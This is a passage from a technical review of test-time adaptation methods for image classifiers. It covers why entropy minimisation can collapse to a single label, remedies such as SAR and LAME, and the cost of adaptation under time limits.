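| | DDA | 36.2 | 36.1 | 36.1 |
| | Tent | 47.3 | 47.7 | 16.5 |
| | EATA | 49.9 | 46.6 | 55.7 |
| | SAR | 58.0 | 56.3 | 57.1 |

On the batch-norm ResNet-50, the two methods that process each image separately are clearly safer. With a batch size of one, Tent's accuracy is 0.1%, no better than random guessing among 1,000 classes. Tent may fail because it discards the stored statistics, not because of its gradient steps. In the *SITA* experiments, discarding them was enough to reduce a ResNet-50's accuracy to 0.3% when the new statistics came from one image.

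The ranking changes on ViT-Base, where SAR beat MEMO by at least 17 points in every test and even Tent beat MEMO in two of the three. MEMO was unaffected by all three difficulties, but it could not learn from the other images, and on this network that disadvantage outweighed the benefit. *Adapt in the Wild* introduces SAR², a successor to SAR that widens the gap, reaching 67.4% on ViT-Base with a batch size of one.

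The two sets of experiments give conflicting results about which difficulties harm networks without batch normalisation. Mixed corruptions made Tent fail on ViT-Base but not on Swin-T or ConvNeXt-T, while a batch size of one made it fail on Swin-T and ConvNeXt-T but not on ViT-Base. Gao and colleagues' stream was 15 times as long as Niu and colleagues' single-corruption tests, which gives errors more time to build up. Learning rates also matter, because a batch size of one means 64 times as many gradient steps as a batch size of 64.

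### How repeated entropy steps lead to one answer

In the worst of these failures, called collapse, the network confidently gives every image the same label. Tent minimises the entropy of the network's predictions, and collapse brings that entropy close to zero, its lowest possible value.

A two-class model shows when gradient steps lead there. The classes are equally common, and the classifier computes one score per image, which is $+s$ for class 1 and $-s$ for class 2. It gives class 1 the probability $\sigma(u) = 1/(1+e^{-u})$, where $u$ is the score. All its answers are therefore correct. An online method can change only one number, $b$, which the classifier adds to every score. With $h(u)$ for the entropy of a prediction with score $u$, the mean entropy is

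$$L(b) = \tfrac{1}{2}\,h(s+b) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,h(-s+b)$$

At $b = 0$ the two classes pull equally hard in opposite directions and the gradient is zero. In practice a batch contains slightly more of one class and moves $b$ a little. The curvature of the loss determines what happens next:

$$L''(0) = -\,\sigma(s)\,\big(1-\sigma(s)\big)\,\big(1 - s\tanh(s/2)\big)$$

When the curvature is positive, later steps bring $b$ back towards zero. When it is negative, each step moves $b$ further away, until the classifier predicts the same class for every image. The curvature is negative when $s$ is below about 1.54, that is, when the classifier gives its answers a probability below about 82%. In this model, even a classifier with perfect accuracy collapses if its confidence is below that level.

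The 82% does not carry over to real networks, which can also lower entropy by enlarging all their scores without changing any answers. But judging by the model, collapse should be more likely under strong corruption, which makes predictions less confident. Niu and colleagues observed this with Tent on a group-norm ResNet-50. On Gaussian noise at severity 5, the predictions gradually converged on a single class, while at severity 3 adaptation worked throughout. The gradients grew sharply before the collapse and then fell almost to zero, which left too little signal for the network to recover.

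A stream ordered by class can make even a confident classifier fail. If only images of class 1 arrive, the second term of the loss disappears and every step raises $b$. Once $b$ exceeds $s$, the classifier mislabels the first images of class 2. *Parameter-free Online Test-time Adaptation* (Boudiaf, Mueller and colleagues, 2022) describes the same process geometrically. Each step pushes the boundary between the classes away from the current images, and after enough batches of one class, the boundary has moved past the images of the other class.

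Collapse can also be hard to notice without labels. Boudiaf and colleagues ran entropy minimisation on a class-ordered stream with three learning rates. Accuracy collapsed with two of them, but the entropy curves did not clearly show which two. When they chose the settings on one of 12 test scenarios and applied them to the others, accuracy fell, in the worst case, to 66 points below that of the unadapted network. A user who does not know what the stream will look like cannot avoid this risk by careful tuning.

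*Adapt in the Wild* proposes warning signs of collapse that need no labels. One is to average the network's internal features over a batch and classify the average. If the network treats the classes evenly, this prediction should be very uncertain. In the run that collapsed, it became confident early, and later different features increasingly carried the same information. The test used a shuffled stream. If a whole batch shows one class, the averaged features should give a confident prediction even in a healthy network, so this sign is least useful on streams ordered by class, where a warning is most needed.

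MEMO avoids collapse only because it resets the model after each input. When Zhang and colleagues let it carry its changes forward in preliminary experiments, it tended to predict the same label with maximal confidence for every input. Its use of augmented views therefore does not prevent collapse, which is consistent with its loss, since a constant, fully confident prediction has zero marginal entropy.

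Their experiment with Tent on the RVT*-small transformer is less direct evidence. Tuning all parameters raised the error on ImageNet-R from 52.3% to 74.1%, although tuning only the scales and shifts had lowered it slightly. A network that gave every image the same label would have an error of about 99%, because ImageNet-R has 200 classes. This network may therefore have collapsed late in the stream or deteriorated without collapsing. Tuning all parameters did help on ImageNet-C.

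### A stream without collapse

In August 2026, Guha Majumdar and Saha reported that Tent ran for 256 batches without a reset and showed no sign of collapse. Their stream used CIFAR-10-C images at severity 5, with six corruptions in blocks of 32 batches, and then repeated the first two, Gaussian noise and motion blur. From the first appearance to the second, Tent's accuracy rose from 74.4% to 76.4% on Gaussian noise and from 86.5% to 86.7% on motion blur.

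Collapse was less likely in this stream for several reasons. It had ten classes instead of 1,000, each batch contained a single corruption, and Tent tuned only the scales and shifts of the batch-norm layers. Re-estimating the batch-norm statistics already gave about 80% accuracy at this severity, so most of the predictions that Tent reinforced were correct. The stream was also short, while Gao and colleagues' pooled ImageNet-C images make about 11,700 batches of 64, roughly 46 times as many.

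The study also found no collapse with batch-norm re-estimation or EATA, but these results add little. Re-estimation starts afresh with each batch, so errors cannot accumulate, and EATA's filter had stopped nearly all its gradient steps. Only Tent's result shows that online entropy minimisation can be stable under favourable conditions.

Moderately small batches did little harm in the same study. Averaged over the six corruptions at severities 3 and 5, the unadapted network scored 68.5%, while Tent scored 83.8% with batches of 32, 85.1% with 128 and 84.8% with 512. Larger batches give better statistics but fewer gradient steps for the same number of images, which may explain the slight drop from 128 to 512. On ImageNet-C, Niu and colleagues found that Tent's accuracy on the batch-norm ResNet-50 fell steeply only below a batch size of eight.

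### Remedies and their limits

*Continual Test-Time Adaptation in Computer Vision* distinguishes two dangers in long streams: early mistakes can lead to later ones, and the network can lose what it learned in training. Resets remove both but also discard anything useful learned from earlier images. SAR therefore resets only when a running average of the entropy becomes suspiciously low. It also skips images whose predictions have an entropy above 2.76 nats, 40% of the maximum for 1,000 classes, because many of these produce large and unreliable gradients. For the remaining images, it searches for parameter values at which a small change would not raise the entropy much, so that one bad step does less damage. Methods can also limit how much the network changes. Tent and SAR tune only scales and shifts, EATA penalises changes to parameters that matter for ordinary images, and *Universal Test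 Time Adaptation Through Weight Ensembling Diversity Weighting and Prior* (Marsden, 2024) keeps averaging the adapted parameters with the original ones. For streams with related images, *Robust Test Time Adaptation in Dynamic Scenarios* (Yuan, 2023) replaces the statistics of each batch with a running average and learns from a small memory that balances the predicted classes.

Niu and colleagues measured the effect of SAR's parts on class-ordered streams at severity 5. Each row adds one part to those above it.

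| Version | ResNet-50, group norm (%) | ViT-Base (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Unadapted | 30.6 | 29.9 |
| Entropy steps alone | 24.6 | 47.6 |
| Skipping uncertain images | 31.7 | 53.1 |
| Less sensitive parameter values | 37.0 | 54.5 |
| Automatic reset | 37.0 | 58.2 |

The automatic reset, a safeguard against collapse, changed nothing on the ResNet, but on ViT-Base it raised accuracy from 19.7% to 49.1% under snow and from 22.1% to 48.3% under frost. Limiting the size of the gradients worked badly, because a limit small enough to prevent collapse on shot noise also prevented almost all of the gain in accuracy.

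These remedies can still fail on longer streams. *Adapt in the Wild* tested DeYO and ReCAP, two recent methods that select which images to learn from, by adapting them continuously across corruptions with images arriving in class order. On the group-norm ResNet-50, their accuracy fell close to zero on several blur and weather corruptions. SAR² stayed more accurate because it adds two penalties to the loss, one for redundant features and one for predictions that favour some classes. It computes both from stored averages for each class, so it does not need a balanced batch.

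Boudiaf and colleagues avoid the problem by leaving the network's parameters unchanged. Their method, LAME, adjusts the network's class probabilities for a batch so that images with similar features receive similar labels, while staying close to the original predictions. It keeps nothing from earlier batches, so errors cannot build up. It needs no gradients, and in their measurements it uses half the running time and memory of existing adaptation methods.

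LAME makes similar images in a batch agree on a label, which suits a stream in which neighbouring images often show the same class. In a shuffled batch of 64 images from 1,000 classes, few images share a label, so this can introduce errors. *Tempora* (Sreeram, Kwon and Mascolo, 2026) reports 17.4% accuracy for LAME on shuffled ImageNet-C images at severity 5, compared with 18.2% for the unadapted network. LAME can help when images are grouped by class, which is the order in which Tent fails, so a user has to know which kind of stream to expect.

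### Time per image

Methods that process each image independently of the others require a lot of computation. Zhang and colleagues timed three such methods with a ResNet-50, on four Intel Xeon processors and one TITAN RTX graphics card.

| Method | 64 views (seconds per image) | 4 views (seconds per image) |
|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | 0.774 | 0.063 |
| MEMO | 0.975 | 0.104 |
| Single-image batch-norm re-estimation (no views) | 0.025 | 0.025 |

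With 64 views, most of the time went into making them, because the program produced AugMix images one after another. Going from four views to 64 added about 0.012 seconds per extra view to plain averaging, including the time to classify it. MEMO took 64% longer than averaging with four views but only 26% longer with 64, partly because slow image processing took up so much of the total time for both methods. Making the views in parallel would speed up both methods, but MEMO's gradient step would then be a larger part of its total time.

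On a standard ResNet-50, MEMO took 39 times as long as single-image re-estimation and lowered the mCE on ImageNet-C by only 1.5 points more, so the simpler method is the better choice when time is limited. MEMO's extra time is easier to justify on RVT*-small, where re-estimation gave little of the gain. Using fewer views also saves time, and Zhang and colleagues found that four or eight already gave substantial improvements on ImageNet-R. They suggest saving more time by adapting only when the network is unsure, but this requires that image corruption has not distorted the network's confidence values.

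Online methods are much faster than MEMO and DDA because they spread the work over a batch. Niu and colleagues timed several methods on 50,000 images, using a group-norm ResNet-50 and a V100 graphics card. Tent took 110 seconds, SAR 115 seconds, MEMO 55,980 seconds (about 15.5 hours) and DDA more than 40 hours. MEMO runs the network forwards and backwards about 64 times as often as Tent, which would account for roughly two hours. Most of the remaining time probably went into AugMix.

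Times from different papers are not comparable. DDA took 2.9 seconds per image in these tests but 13.5 seconds in Gao and colleagues' tests, where MEMO took 0.7 seconds. A faster sampling method reduced DDA's time to 2.4 seconds but lowered its accuracy from 29.7% to 27.0%, still above MEMO's 24.7%.

### When late answers lose value

Standard benchmarks supply each batch only after a method has finished with the previous one. Sreeram and colleagues built Tempora to measure what happens when batches keep arriving regardless. They ran nine adaptation methods on ImageNet-C at severity 5, with a ResNet-50 and batches of 64. On their graphics card, ordinary prediction took about 39 milliseconds per batch, compared with 41 for batch-norm re-estimation and 97 for Tent. Tent predicts before it takes its gradient step, so its extra time mostly delays the next batch.

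Tempora has three scores, each for a different kind of deadline.

With hard deadlines, batches arrive at fixed intervals, and the system loses any batch it cannot start in time. The score is the share of batches it processes multiplied by its accuracy on them. If a batch arrives every 39.9 milliseconds, Tent processes 41.2% of them with 40.3% accuracy and scores 16.6%.

**Gradual loss of value.** The system answers every batch, but a correct answer is worth less when it is late. With $\lambda$ for the ordinary prediction time, $d$ for the extra delay and $T$ for the total waiting time at which an answer loses half its value, the remaining value is

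$$\kappa = \frac{1}{1 + d/(T-\lambda)}$$

For $T = 50$ milliseconds, Tent's delay of about 57 milliseconds leaves its predictions with 15% of their value, which reduces its accuracy of 42.9% to a score of 6.5%.

The system has a fixed budget of extra time for adaptation over the whole stream. When the budget runs out, it freezes the network and continues with ordinary prediction.

The table gives the scores under the strictest version of each deadline. ETA is EATA without its penalty on changes to important parameters, SHOT-IM trains the model to make predictions that are individually confident but collectively spread over the classes, and CMF is a more recent gradient method.

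| Method | No time limit (%) | Hard deadlines (%) | Gradual loss (%) | Budget of 1 second (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unadapted | 18.2 | 18.2 | 18.2 | 18.2 |
| Batch-norm re-estimation | 31.7 | 30.8 | 28.4 | 31.7 |
| Tent | 42.9 | 16.6 | 6.5 | 0.8 |
| ETA | 48.4 | 18.7 | 7.2 | 0.9 |
| SHOT-IM | 42.4 | 13.5 | 4.7 | 32.2 |
| CMF | 49.1 | 11.5 | 3.8 | 0.5 |
| SAR | 44.1 | 7.8 | 2.7 | 0.4 |

Without a time limit, every gradient method in the table beats batch-norm re-estimation by more than ten points. Under strict hard deadlines, however, re-estimation beats all of them by at least 12 points, and most of them do worse than no adaptation. To match re-estimation, ETA would need about 75% accuracy on the batches it serves, far above what any of these methods achieves on ImageNet-C.

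The near-zero scores in the last column have a different cause. Most gradient methods used up the time budget within about 20 batches, after which their networks were frozen and accuracy fell to 0.1%. Sreeram and colleagues attribute this to the batch-norm statistics. The frozen networks relied on running averages from too few batches, while SHOT-IM had kept the statistics from training. Continuing to normalise with each new batch takes only about a millisecond and would probably have prevented the failure. The column therefore shows the danger of freezing a network before its running averages cover enough batches, but it is little evidence of whether the gradient steps were worth the time they took.

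As the deadlines relax, the ranking of methods gradually returns to what it is without a time limit. The average rank correlation between the rankings with hard deadlines and without a limit is −0.19 when batches arrive at the maximum rate and 0.97 at a quarter of that rate. Over all 240 combinations of corruption and deadline, ETA ranked first most often, in 103, although it never ranked first without a time limit. CMF, the most accurate method on ten of the 15 corruptions without a limit, ranked first in 29. The exact figures depend on the hardware and the network, and come from a single random seed.

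Sreeram and colleagues left out MEMO and DDA because they expected the gains to be too small for the time required. They also did not test plain averaging. A rough calculation supports leaving out methods that need many views when the processor is already fully occupied. Using four views per image quadruples the network's work, so it can process only about a quarter of the batches and cannot score above 25% under hard deadlines, even if every prediction it makes is correct. With 64 views, the ceiling is 1.6%.

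If one image arrives per second, plain averaging with 64 views is fast enough to keep up on Zhang and colleagues' hardware, and MEMO is just fast enough. Slow arrival is harder for Tent and batch-norm re-estimation, which would have to wait about a minute to collect a batch of 64 or use statistics from very few images.
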